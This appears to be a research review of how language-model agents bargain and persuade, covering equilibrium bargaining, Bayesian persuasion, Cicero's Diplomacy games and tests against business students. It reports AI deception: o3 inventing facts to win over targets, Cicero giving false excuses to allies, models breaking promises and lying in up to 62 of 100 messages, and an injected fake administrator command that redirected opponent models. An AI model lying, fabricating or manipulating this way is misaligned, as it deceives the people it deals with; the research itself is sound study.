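If the other side doesn't play its equilibrium strategy, an agent that follows the solver may get a worse deal than it could have. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how far language models depart from equilibrium in a bargaining problem that economists had already solved.

A seller can make goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. They take turns for up to ten rounds, each time proposing a quantity and a total payment and attaching a message. Both know how patient each side is. A party with a patience of 0.9 loses 10% of a deal's value for every round of delay, and a party with a patience of 0.4 loses 60%.

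The buyer wants the seller to believe that demand is low, because the seller would then ask for less. In equilibrium, the seller anticipates this. When the seller goes first, it offers a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer answers with a smaller order. The seller learns the demand from the buyer's response, so every negotiation ends by the second round.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from the 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with itself.

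| | Equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to reach agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 100% | 95.4% |
| Share of the possible surplus, counting delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is impatient (0.4 against 0.9) | 13% | 40.2% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is impatient (0.9 against 0.4) | 91% | 70.9% |

The models almost always reached a good deal, but they took more than twice as long as they should have. They favored the more patient side, but not nearly as much as the theory recommends. All nine models pulled the deal towards an even split.

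Their opening offers partly explain the delay. Buyers who went first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which is close to the equilibrium. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units, roughly the average of the two possible demands. That offer suits neither type of buyer and does little to reveal which type the seller faces.

High-demand buyers sometimes pretended that demand was low. They did so least when they were impatient, although in equilibrium impatient buyers would pretend more. The models seem able to use this tactic, but without calculating when it would benefit them.

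The split also depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The equilibrium is the same for all of them, so a planner that relied on it would be wrong about each in a different way. piKL avoids a similar mistake with people by keeping its predictions close to what people usually do.

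Liang and Xu also removed the messages and left only the numbers. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while the split moved in the seller's favour for two of Google's models. The messages evidently affected the split, but not in a consistent direction. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason led to quicker agreements but didn't change the split. No people took part. The models are about a year old, and the newest ones may play closer to equilibrium.

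### Bayesian persuasion

The buyer in that game already knows the demand when deciding what to say. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a speaker could achieve by deciding in advance what the listener will find out.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both start out believing that this probability is 30%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and has to report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

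With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is unreliable in a carefully chosen way. It always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants, but it also does so for some fraction x of the innocent ones. After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x)

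The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, so x can be as high as 3/7. For 100 defendants, that gives:

| | Report says "guilty" | Report says "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She hasn't made a reasoning error, because half of those 60 are guilty, which is enough for her to convict.

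The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief. She ends up 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and 0% sure the rest of the time, which still averages 30% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can only control how her belief is spread out, and the best plan raises it just to the point where she will convict, as often as possible. The judge gains nothing from this, since she decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking.

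### Why negotiators rarely have this power

The result assumes commitment, which *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three parts. The speaker chooses a rule for what to say before learning the facts, tells the listener honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. Without commitment, Bayesian persuasion becomes cheap talk. If the prosecutor could say anything after seeing the evidence, he would always say "guilty". The judge would then learn nothing and acquit everyone, so the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

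Ordinary negotiation doesn't meet these conditions. A desk buyer who names a limit hasn't shown the seller a rule for what they would have said if the limit had been higher. A school with a published grading policy comes closer, and so may a speaker who deals with many listeners and has a reputation to protect. Kamenica (2019) notes that a speaker can also get the same results by publicly choosing how much to find out, then deciding how much of it to reveal in messages the listener can verify. A seller who hires an inspector and can show the report has some of the prosecutor's power, but most chat messages come with no such proof.

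Lin and colleagues point out that a listener can always ignore even a committed speaker, much as a negotiator can walk away. The judge could refuse to convict anyone unless the prosecutor ran a more informative investigation. She would lose nothing by carrying out this threat, since she is right 70% of the time either way, but the prosecutor would lose every conviction. Lin and colleagues expect listeners to bargain like this when they know what the speaker wants and the speaker cannot lock in the first proposal.

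### Does a persuader need a listener model?

The prosecutor's plan works because he knows exactly what the judge believes and what would make her convict. He has a listener model, which is an estimate of what the other party believes, wants and will do after a given message. A good persuader would seem to need one. GDP-Zero prompts ChatGPT to play the listener, and Hong and colleagues' network learns its listener model from examples.

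Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others' behaviour through their beliefs and desires. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

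Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The game is set up so that the target prefers C at first, would switch to A after learning two particular facts, and would choose B after learning everything. The persuader therefore has to share those two facts without sharing everything. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask or guess.

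The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments. In the first, the target was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything and always chose the best proposal given what it knew. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people used their own values.

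| Target | Condition | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than a persuader who disclosed facts at random, who would win at most 7.5% of games against the bot. It could work out which facts to disclose when it was given the target's knowledge and values, but it was poor at finding them out. On average, it asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts.

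This weakness stopped mattering when the targets were human. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition of the second experiment, but it still succeeded about half the time. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but not in the hidden one.

To see how much of this success came from the facts, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden condition, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, so something other than the facts was persuading people.

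Part of the explanation is harmless. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept its earlier preference, while people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People also said what they cared about without being asked. They never ended up with a worse proposal than the bot would have chosen, and in 19% of games they got a better one.

Rhetoric probably helped too. In one conversation from the third experiment, o3 told a target that a proposal's turbines turned at less than five revolutions a minute and that towns would receive a 2% royalty. The game specified only whether each proposal would increase or decrease things like energy production, so o3 made these details up. Its messages were about three times as long as people's, but length doesn't seem to explain its success, because longer messages were associated with fewer wins in the second experiment.

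The researchers collected 413 games in the second experiment and kept 184. They dropped 47 because somebody didn't finish, and 182 because the target's first choice was not the best one under the assigned values. Targets made that choice before any messages, so the persuader can't have influenced it. But the remaining targets were probably more careful than average, and each figure for human targets in that experiment is based on only 35 to 62 games.

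The third experiment lost even more, keeping 146 of 422 games. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, after the researchers excluded 78% of the completed games in that condition. When they put the excluded targets back, o3 still beat human persuaders in both conditions, but the difference between its hidden and revealed results was no longer significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that knowing the target's values helped o3 persuade real people.

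Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuaded people without planning around their beliefs and values. The bot experiment supports this, though o3 may also have struggled because the bot was an unhelpful partner, and newer models may ask better questions. Modelling the listener clearly matters when the listener responds only to the right facts. Most people in these experiments were more cooperative, and human persuaders didn't model them much either. In the hidden condition, human persuaders asked the bot roughly six questions per game but asked other people fewer than two.

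## What Cicero's games show about persuasion

The persuaders in Moore and colleagues' experiments each faced one listener, who wasn't competing with them. A Diplomacy player has to win over some of six rivals, who are also talking to each other during the same few minutes. Cicero did very well against people in this setting, but it also had a strong planner, so its results reflect its moves as well as its words.

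### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league that had 21 participants.

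Each turn allowed five minutes for talks. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game and received about 160. The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research, but the researchers didn't tell players that an AI was in their game. Nothing the players wrote during the games suggested that they had noticed, although one mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards. Cicero's messages could therefore pass as a person's in fast games, but that doesn't show that they changed what players did.

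### Why the score cannot settle the question

A high score in Diplomacy, like a good price in haggling, doesn't show how much the agent's words contributed. Diplodocus, a related agent that plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, averaged 27% in its tournament against people. The rules and opponents were different from Cicero's, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but strong planning can evidently produce a score of this size without any words.

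An agent's moves can win a person's trust, as a persuasive message might. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. Zijlstra was playing Austria in a game without messages when the AI agent Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into an Austrian home centre, which players often take as an act of war. Diplodocus then repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian units that didn't need the help. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance, began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus attacked at once. This account is one player's memory of one game.

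Cicero's messages could also affect its score without persuading anyone to make a particular move. If people tend to attack players who never write to them, friendly small talk would help it a lot. Researchers could test this by having Cicero play people with and without messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a version of this test in which Cicero could send people only information about moves, but in the experiments they completed, they tested whether individual messages changed what players did.

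### Measuring persuasion by its effect on orders

In their example, England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia next turn if it had a unit in Sweden, and promises to support a move there. Germany had been planning to send its fleet to the North Sea, but it agrees to go to Sweden. Two of the possible outcomes are:

- The German fleet moves to Sweden, which counts as persuasion because Germany had planned something else.
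- The German fleet attacks Norway, which England holds. This counts as a broken commitment.

People entered their planned orders before each round of talks, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from the intents that guided its messages. To record what players said, the researchers trained a parser that turns a sentence into a structured record of who is moving or supporting what. Annotators prepared 8,878 messages to train the parser and found nothing about the game to record in about half.

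This measure of persuasion doesn't isolate the effect of wording. If England's suggestion is excellent, Germany may follow it however clumsily England puts it. England also gets the credit if Germany changed its plan because of something Russia wrote. The measure also misses cases where a player talks someone into keeping an existing plan, or wins a promise of alliance without mentioning a specific move.

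### Cicero talking to copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were of one of three kinds, with 60 games for each:

- Cicero's normal messages;
- only those messages that concerned actions in the game;
- random messages from old human games, matched by country and year.

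The country a copy of Cicero played affected its result far more than its messages did. France finished with 2.8 more supply centres than Russia, the median country. Messages about game actions, the most effective kind, added only 0.2 centres more than random messages.

That ratio is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of communication runs from −0.5 to 0.9 centres, so it includes zero, and at the top of the range the country would matter only about three times as much as communication. A strong starting position also doesn't make talking useless. Cicero's normal messages did not do significantly better than random ones, which is more informative than the ratio.

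But the listeners were also copies of Cicero, with the same planner as the speaker, so they may often have found the same joint moves without being told. In the developers' own simulations, writing more messages had also made almost no difference against copies of Cicero. People don't share Cicero's planner, so they might gain more from its suggestions.

### Cicero against people who expected bots

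The researchers then ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums, who were paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The players knew they would face a computer, but not which countries it controlled.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had been equally likely to win, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that Cicero was the stronger player, though less dramatic than the raw count. Its advantage varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people, but as Italy it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people. These averages come from small numbers of games. Only five people played England, for example.

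About 8% of messages tried to persuade, whether a person or Cicero had written them. The attempts differed in how often they worked:

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People's success rate at persuading other people was about twice Cicero's. The percentages correspond to roughly 40 successes by people and 60 by Cicero, which sent people about three times as many messages as they sent each other. Copies of Cicero filled 99 places in the games, so each averaged less than one success per game. Even allowing for cases that the parser missed, such rare successes seem unlikely to account for most of Cicero's victories.

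It is less clear that Cicero's messages were worse than people's. Players who know that bots are present may discount good advice from anyone who sounds like a bot. They may also prefer to team up with other people, which would raise the success rate between people regardless of what they wrote. Cicero may also have asked for different things than people did, since its planner picks the plausible request that benefits Cicero most. An experimenter could separate these explanations by sending the same suggestion under a human name and under Cicero's.

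How well players could tell bots from humans is also uncertain. Players guessed throughout each game which opponents were bots, and the researchers measured their guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of bots that players caught. The score rose from 0.58 at the end of the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and the researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. But about two thirds of a typical player's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score measures how well players detected bots rather than humans, a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8. In a survey, only 29% of responses agreed with "I am able to identify all AIs."

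Two limits of the study could hide some of people's persuasive skill. First, turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league but still short for six separate conversations. Cicero averaged about 205 messages per game and people about 107. The researchers suggest that longer turns might improve the quality of communication, particularly for inexperienced players. Second, their parser looked back only one message when it searched for a suggestion or promise, so it would have missed agreements that took a long discussion.

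The automatic measure was fairly accurate for persuasion. About 81% of the cases it found were real (its precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (its recall). It was less reliable for broken commitments.

### Suspicion and broken commitments

Cicero broke its commitments to people less often than people broke theirs, according to the automatic measure. Experts checked the measure on 4,792 messages and judged 28 of them deceptive. The measure flagged 20 of those 28 (71% recall) but also flagged 19 others (51% precision).

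Those 19 false alarms amount to 0.4% of the messages that the experts considered honest, which is large compared with the 0.76% rate for Cicero's messages to people. If false alarms were equally common for all senders, removing them would leave about 0.4% for Cicero and 0.8% to 1.1% for people, so Cicero's rate would still be lower. But the parser might have made more mistakes with one style of writing than with the other. In one case, Italy agreed to leave Serbia if another unit forced it out, but the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia.

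Although Cicero broke fewer commitments than human players did, people marked 14.4% of the messages they received from it as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In the survey, people agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players did.

These suspicions were almost useless for detecting lies. People flagged 162 messages from other people, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Senders admitted to 45 lies in all, so recipients caught about one in nine.

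People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2.0% of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. That belief had some basis, because Cicero's planner has no explicit model of how trust changes over a game.

Lies and broken commitments mostly did not overlap. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent and found 16 deceptive ones, only three of which the senders had marked as lies. In one of the games, the person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as truthful and then moved into Burgundy. The player may have deliberately labelled a lie as truthful, or may have changed their mind after sending the message.

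Zijlstra, in Dharna and colleagues' collection, describes a pattern that neither measure covers. When Cicero had chosen a move an ally would dislike, it often stopped writing to that ally. On the next turn, it often apologised and said it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Players frequently accepted this as an honest mistake and went on cooperating, unless Cicero used the excuse on them more than once.

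Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned the excuse from human games, where players often give it after a silence, and attributes Cicero's silence to its message filters. The value filter always keeps five of Cicero's eight drafts, so other checks probably contributed. Neither silence nor a false excuse breaks a commitment, but the excuse is relevant to the dispute over Cicero's honesty. If it worked as often as Zijlstra remembers, it was among Cicero's most effective uses of language. It wouldn't have counted as persuasion in the 24 games, because it kept an ally without changing any of the ally's planned moves.

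### Cicero's advice to human players

Another way to separate the effects of Cicero's moves from those of its messages is to offer each to human players as advice. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) used Cicero to advise 41 people, some of whom had never played Diplomacy, in 12 games. On each turn, a player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The choice was random, so it didn't depend on the player's skill.

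The researchers compared how many supply centres players gained or lost per turn. Players did slightly better than average when they received only suggested moves, and best when they received both moves and messages. They did worse than average when they received only suggested messages. Cicero's messages therefore seem to have helped people only when they came with its moves.

This makes sense given how Cicero writes. A message asking for support in Galicia is useful to a player about to attack Galicia, and may distract one who isn't. But the effects were small. For example, receiving no advice was associated with a loss of only about 0.05 centres per turn.

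Players also rejected most of Cicero's suggestions. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. Some of the rejected messages still influenced what people wrote. For example, Cicero suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" to one player, who sent a full sentence with the same meaning. In another game, Cicero suggested that Italy feign ignorance when Russia complained about a surprise attack. The player instead asked Turkey to help defend the captured province. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the province.

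Cicero itself also played in these games and won eight of the 12.

### The tactics that go with success

Games between people might still show which kinds of message help, even if Cicero's words were not the main reason for its success. Li and colleagues studied 4,000 online games, chosen to include experienced players. They used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to label every message for the eight tactics introduced earlier. To test the labels, three of the researchers labeled 128 messages by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with them was moderate on average.

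The researchers then compared the tactics a player used in a game year with the supply centres that player gained or lost. They also ran a regression that took account of how much each player had written:

| Tactic | What the sender does | Correlation with centres gained | Coefficient after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | Proposes, accepts or asks about a move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
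| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Explains or justifies a move | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | Expresses regret about a past move | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Supports the recipient's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
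| Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

(The paper's text gives the coefficient for rapport as 0.51 instead of 0.41.)

All eight correlations are positive, but even the largest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in results. Much of the pattern seems to come from how much players write. A player who sends 20 sentences is more likely to use any given tactic than one who sends two, and active players may do better for other reasons. After the adjustment for length, only rapport and discussing moves keep a clear positive association with results.

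Four of the coefficients become negative, but this doesn't show that giving reasons or sharing news harms a player. The tactics tend to occur together, and when predictors overlap this much, their effects can be hard to separate in a regression. Reassurance might also be associated with bad results because players offer it when an alliance is already in trouble.

Li and colleagues conclude that appeals to logic and to the speaker's credibility work best, and that players are sceptical of emotional appeals. Their table doesn't support this well. They classify reasoning as an appeal to logic and sharing information as an appeal to credibility, but both have negative coefficients. Rapport, which they classify as an emotional appeal, has the second-largest positive coefficient.

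Players in strong positions may also just have more to discuss, so the researchers compared winners and losers who held the same number of centres. With five centres, future winners used about 20 tactics a year and future losers 12.5. The difference was statistically significant from four centres to eight, but not at three, or at nine and above. The number of centres therefore can't be the whole explanation. But two players with five centres can be in very different positions if one has a loyal neighbour and the other is under attack from two sides.

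### How language models' tactics differ from people's

Li and colleagues also gave three fairly small language models 1,000 situations from the human games and asked them to reply to the latest message in each. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, used the eight tactics in proportions closest to people's. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was furthest from people, differing most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

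The models' messages also varied less in tone than people's. The models tended to affirm the alliance in stock phrases, while people joked, teased, hedged and complained. The models were almost never as frank as one person who told a partner that they had expected nothing from them since the start of the game.

The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from turns after which players gained centres. This brought all three models' mix of tactics closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The changes were modest, and the models still had difficulty with reassurance and personal thoughts. Their word choice did not consistently become more human, and on some measures Magistral's vocabulary moved further from people's.

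A model can use the same tactics as people and still write a message that doesn't make sense. After the extra training, the R1-based model offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. Both moves are impossible in a single turn, but the message still counts as discussing moves. Li and colleagues did not have the models play games, so their results don't show whether the training made the models more persuasive or successful.

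### General language models in full Diplomacy

Later researchers have had general language models play whole games while exchanging messages. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) runs each of its multi-agent setups both with and without the negotiation phase, a comparison that Cicero's games with people lacked.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* made a similar comparison for two models. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined how long France survived, how many centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, and Kimi-K2 scored 40.6. When the players could not talk, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.6 to 3.1 points.

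The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships hurt its results by making it reluctant to take territory from its friends. The other players rated o3 much more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. If so, skill at making friends can lower a player's score, and a win rate would understate that skill. But the games had too much random variation to establish this. The difference in games with messages was well within what chance could produce, and the researchers did not test whether it was really smaller than the difference in games without them.

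The researchers also tested persuasion directly. Turkey began with six enemies and had one round of talks to improve its relations with them, using a method the researchers chose. Lies and sincere apologies did much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies still worked only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message worked 31% of the time. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, another small model, and most people would presumably not obey such a command, so the results reflect that model's weaknesses more than Turkey's skill at persuasion.

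The models often broke their promises. GPT-4o judged eight games for each of four models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models broke promises to support another player's unit or join an attack at the highest rate, 60% to 78%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, because that figure is a share of all its messages, and most of those contained no promise. The models may also have broken some promises through incompetence, since the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid.

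No people took part in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* experiments, which used models from 2025. The researchers list human opponents as future work.

People did play in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used a simpler game, a variant of Risk. Four players negotiate in private, and each has a secret objective. The map is small and mostly hidden from each player, to make negotiation matter more and calculation less. Forty people played 82 games, each against three language models, and won 41.5% of the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions against other models, and a mixed group of models averaged 22.0%.

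The people promised to reinforce another player in only about 6% of their deals, while the mixed group averaged 0.38 such promises per deal. The people also made simpler agreements and talked to more of their opponents than the models did. Models instructed to press for better terms raised their win rate against other models from 22.2% to 30.9%.

Preventing one model from negotiating cut its win rate from 22.2% to 12.3%. This is a much clearer effect of communication than any in Cicero's games against itself, but the model also couldn't join any alliance, while its three rivals could still make deals with one another. The drop shows the value of being able to reach an agreement, and it would look the same if every message had only listed the terms of a deal.

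## What happens when people bargain with language models

When two parties negotiate, the deal is the only result, so an experimenter who sets both sides' limits can calculate exactly how they split the surplus. This is much harder in a board game with several players. Researchers have had people negotiate with AI agents in class exercises, paid laboratory games and calls about real debts. In most of these studies the agent chose its offers as well as its words, so the results are better evidence of bargaining skill than of persuasion.

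### Business students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues tested students at the end of semester-long negotiation courses at an American business school. The researchers cite a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, which found that students with some training don't do significantly worse than professional negotiators.

In each exercise, both sides had private instructions that set out their payoffs and their BATNA. They could write whatever they liked for up to six rounds, and a deal counted only if both confirmed the same terms. PieArena has six exercises:

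| Exercise | What the parties discuss | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven terms, such as salary, start date and location | Students against GPT-5, and models against each other |
| SnyderMed | A similar job offer | Pairs of students, and models against copies of themselves |
| Service Quote | The price of a contractor's work | Models against each other |
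| IP License | A payment for an invention now, and a bonus if regulators approve it | Models against each other |
| Site Purchase | A sale in which the two sides' requirements are incompatible | Models against copies of themselves, as an entry test |

IP License shows how a deal can create value when people disagree about the future. Suppose the firm thinks the chance of approval is 10% and the inventor thinks it is 50%. By their own estimates, a $1 million bonus paid on approval costs the firm $100,000 and is worth $500,000 to the inventor. Both sides should prefer a large bonus and a smaller payment now.

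The students had modest incentives. They received course credit and individual feedback, and wrote an analysis of their own performance in place of a final paper. A $200 lottery for completed deals also gave them a reason to reach an agreement, but not to hold out for a better one.

Both tests with people used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 that newer versions have replaced. In some sessions it had two extra modules, which tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

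| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Deals analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Extra modules | In half of the deals | In all of them |
| Extra coaching for students | None | Lesson on negotiating several terms at once |
| Students' average share of the surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 35.5% to 44.2% | 44.5% to 62.9% |

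The property sale had a fixed surplus of $200,000. Students gained $79,449 of it on average, and GPT-5 gained $120,551. The confidence interval excludes an even split, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The seller's position could still explain some of the gap. Students never played the buyer, and no pairs of students tried this exercise, so two people might also have split the surplus unevenly. For Service Quote, the other exercise about price alone, Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that one role would have earned about 62% of the surplus if both agents had been equally skilled. That advantage is as large as GPT-5's over the students. The property sale may not favour buyers in the same way, but only a test with the roles reversed could show how much of the 60.3% was due to GPT-5's skill.

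The job negotiation avoids this problem because students played both roles. Their 53.8% is not statistically different from an even split. The experiment had an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could easily have missed a small one. Zhu and colleagues interpret the result only as a lack of evidence for a medium or larger difference.

The experiment can't show whether the extra coaching helped the students catch up, because no group did the job negotiation without it. The job negotiation also had more terms and different roles, and students did it as a take-home assignment rather than in class. Those differences may explain why they caught up.

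Both averages cover only completed deals. Students and GPT-5 failed to agree in seven of 89 property negotiations and four of 55 job negotiations. These rates are much lower than those of the reward-trained agents in *Deal or No Deal?*, which people often walked away from. GPT-5 therefore didn't get its share of the property surplus by risking a breakdown in most of its negotiations.

Neither exercise separates wording from offers, because GPT-5 chose both and the researchers report only the final split.

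### What the planning modules added

Before each message, the tracking module has the model write a private summary of the negotiation, which serves as a listener model in ordinary language. The summary lists each side's latest offers and the best complete package the other side has proposed. It also rates how much the other side cares about each term and marks whether each rating is based on what that side said or is a guess.

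The planning module then has the model write a goal for the round, the trades that look possible, the tactics for the next message and a draft offer. The model has instructions to open ambitiously, trade terms that matter little to its own side for ones that matter more, and change tactics if the last round achieved nothing. If the other side proposes a package worse than its best earlier one, the model should point to the earlier package.

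When GPT-5 negotiated the property sale with people, it took 58.1% of the surplus without the modules and 62.4% with them. The difference could easily be due to chance. The two sides discussed only a price, so the modules had no trades between terms to find. They might have helped more in the job negotiation, but every student there faced GPT-5 with the modules, so there is no group without them for comparison.

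The modules made a clearer difference when models negotiated with copies of themselves, although these simulations provide no direct evidence about people. In SnyderMed, pairs of students created 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. Without the modules, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With the modules, five did better and none did significantly worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3%, while GPT-5, which was already at 96.0%, rose only to 97.0%.

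Zhu and colleagues also tested the tracking module alone on 12 of the models. Three improved significantly, compared with six when both modules were used. Writing down a plan therefore helped some models find better trades, whereas Cosentino and colleagues found no such benefit in their simulated car sales. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because models using the PieArena modules write down more, including the other side's priorities.

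Unlike Cicero's planner, these modules don't calculate the value of a deal. The model has to do that itself, although a simple program could do the arithmetic perfectly. GPT-5 correctly calculated its own payoff from a final agreement 99.6% of the time, but OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4% of the time. The modules reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because they gave it more text to keep track of.

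Of the 232 models that Zhu and colleagues could run reliably, 83 failed to walk away in at least one of six attempts at Site Purchase, where no acceptable deal existed.

### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the negotiations between different models and count their lies. It could see each side's private instructions, so it could check claims against them. It counted three kinds of statement as lies:

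- invented facts, such as an order from a boss who doesn't exist;
- false claims about the speaker's own limits or alternatives;
- false claims about the rules of the negotiation.

Vague statements such as "budget is tight" didn't count as lies. By this standard, the reward-trained cologne buyer's claim that it was tight on budget was not a lie, but its claim that it couldn't go above $30 was.

Here are the rates for 12 of the models without the extra modules:

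| Model | Lies per 100 messages, price only | Lies per 100 messages, several terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| o4-mini-high | 46.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Grok 3 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.0 | 47.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
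| Grok 3 Mini | 11.7 | 3.1 |

Most of the models lied more when they negotiated only a price. In those negotiations, most arguments rest on claims the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite and told twice as many lies when there were several terms.

The modules had no consistent effect on honesty. They cut GPT-5's rate from 28.9 to 12.9 when it discussed only price, but raised it from 19.6 to 28.9 when there were several terms. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 37.6 to 62.1 when it discussed only price.

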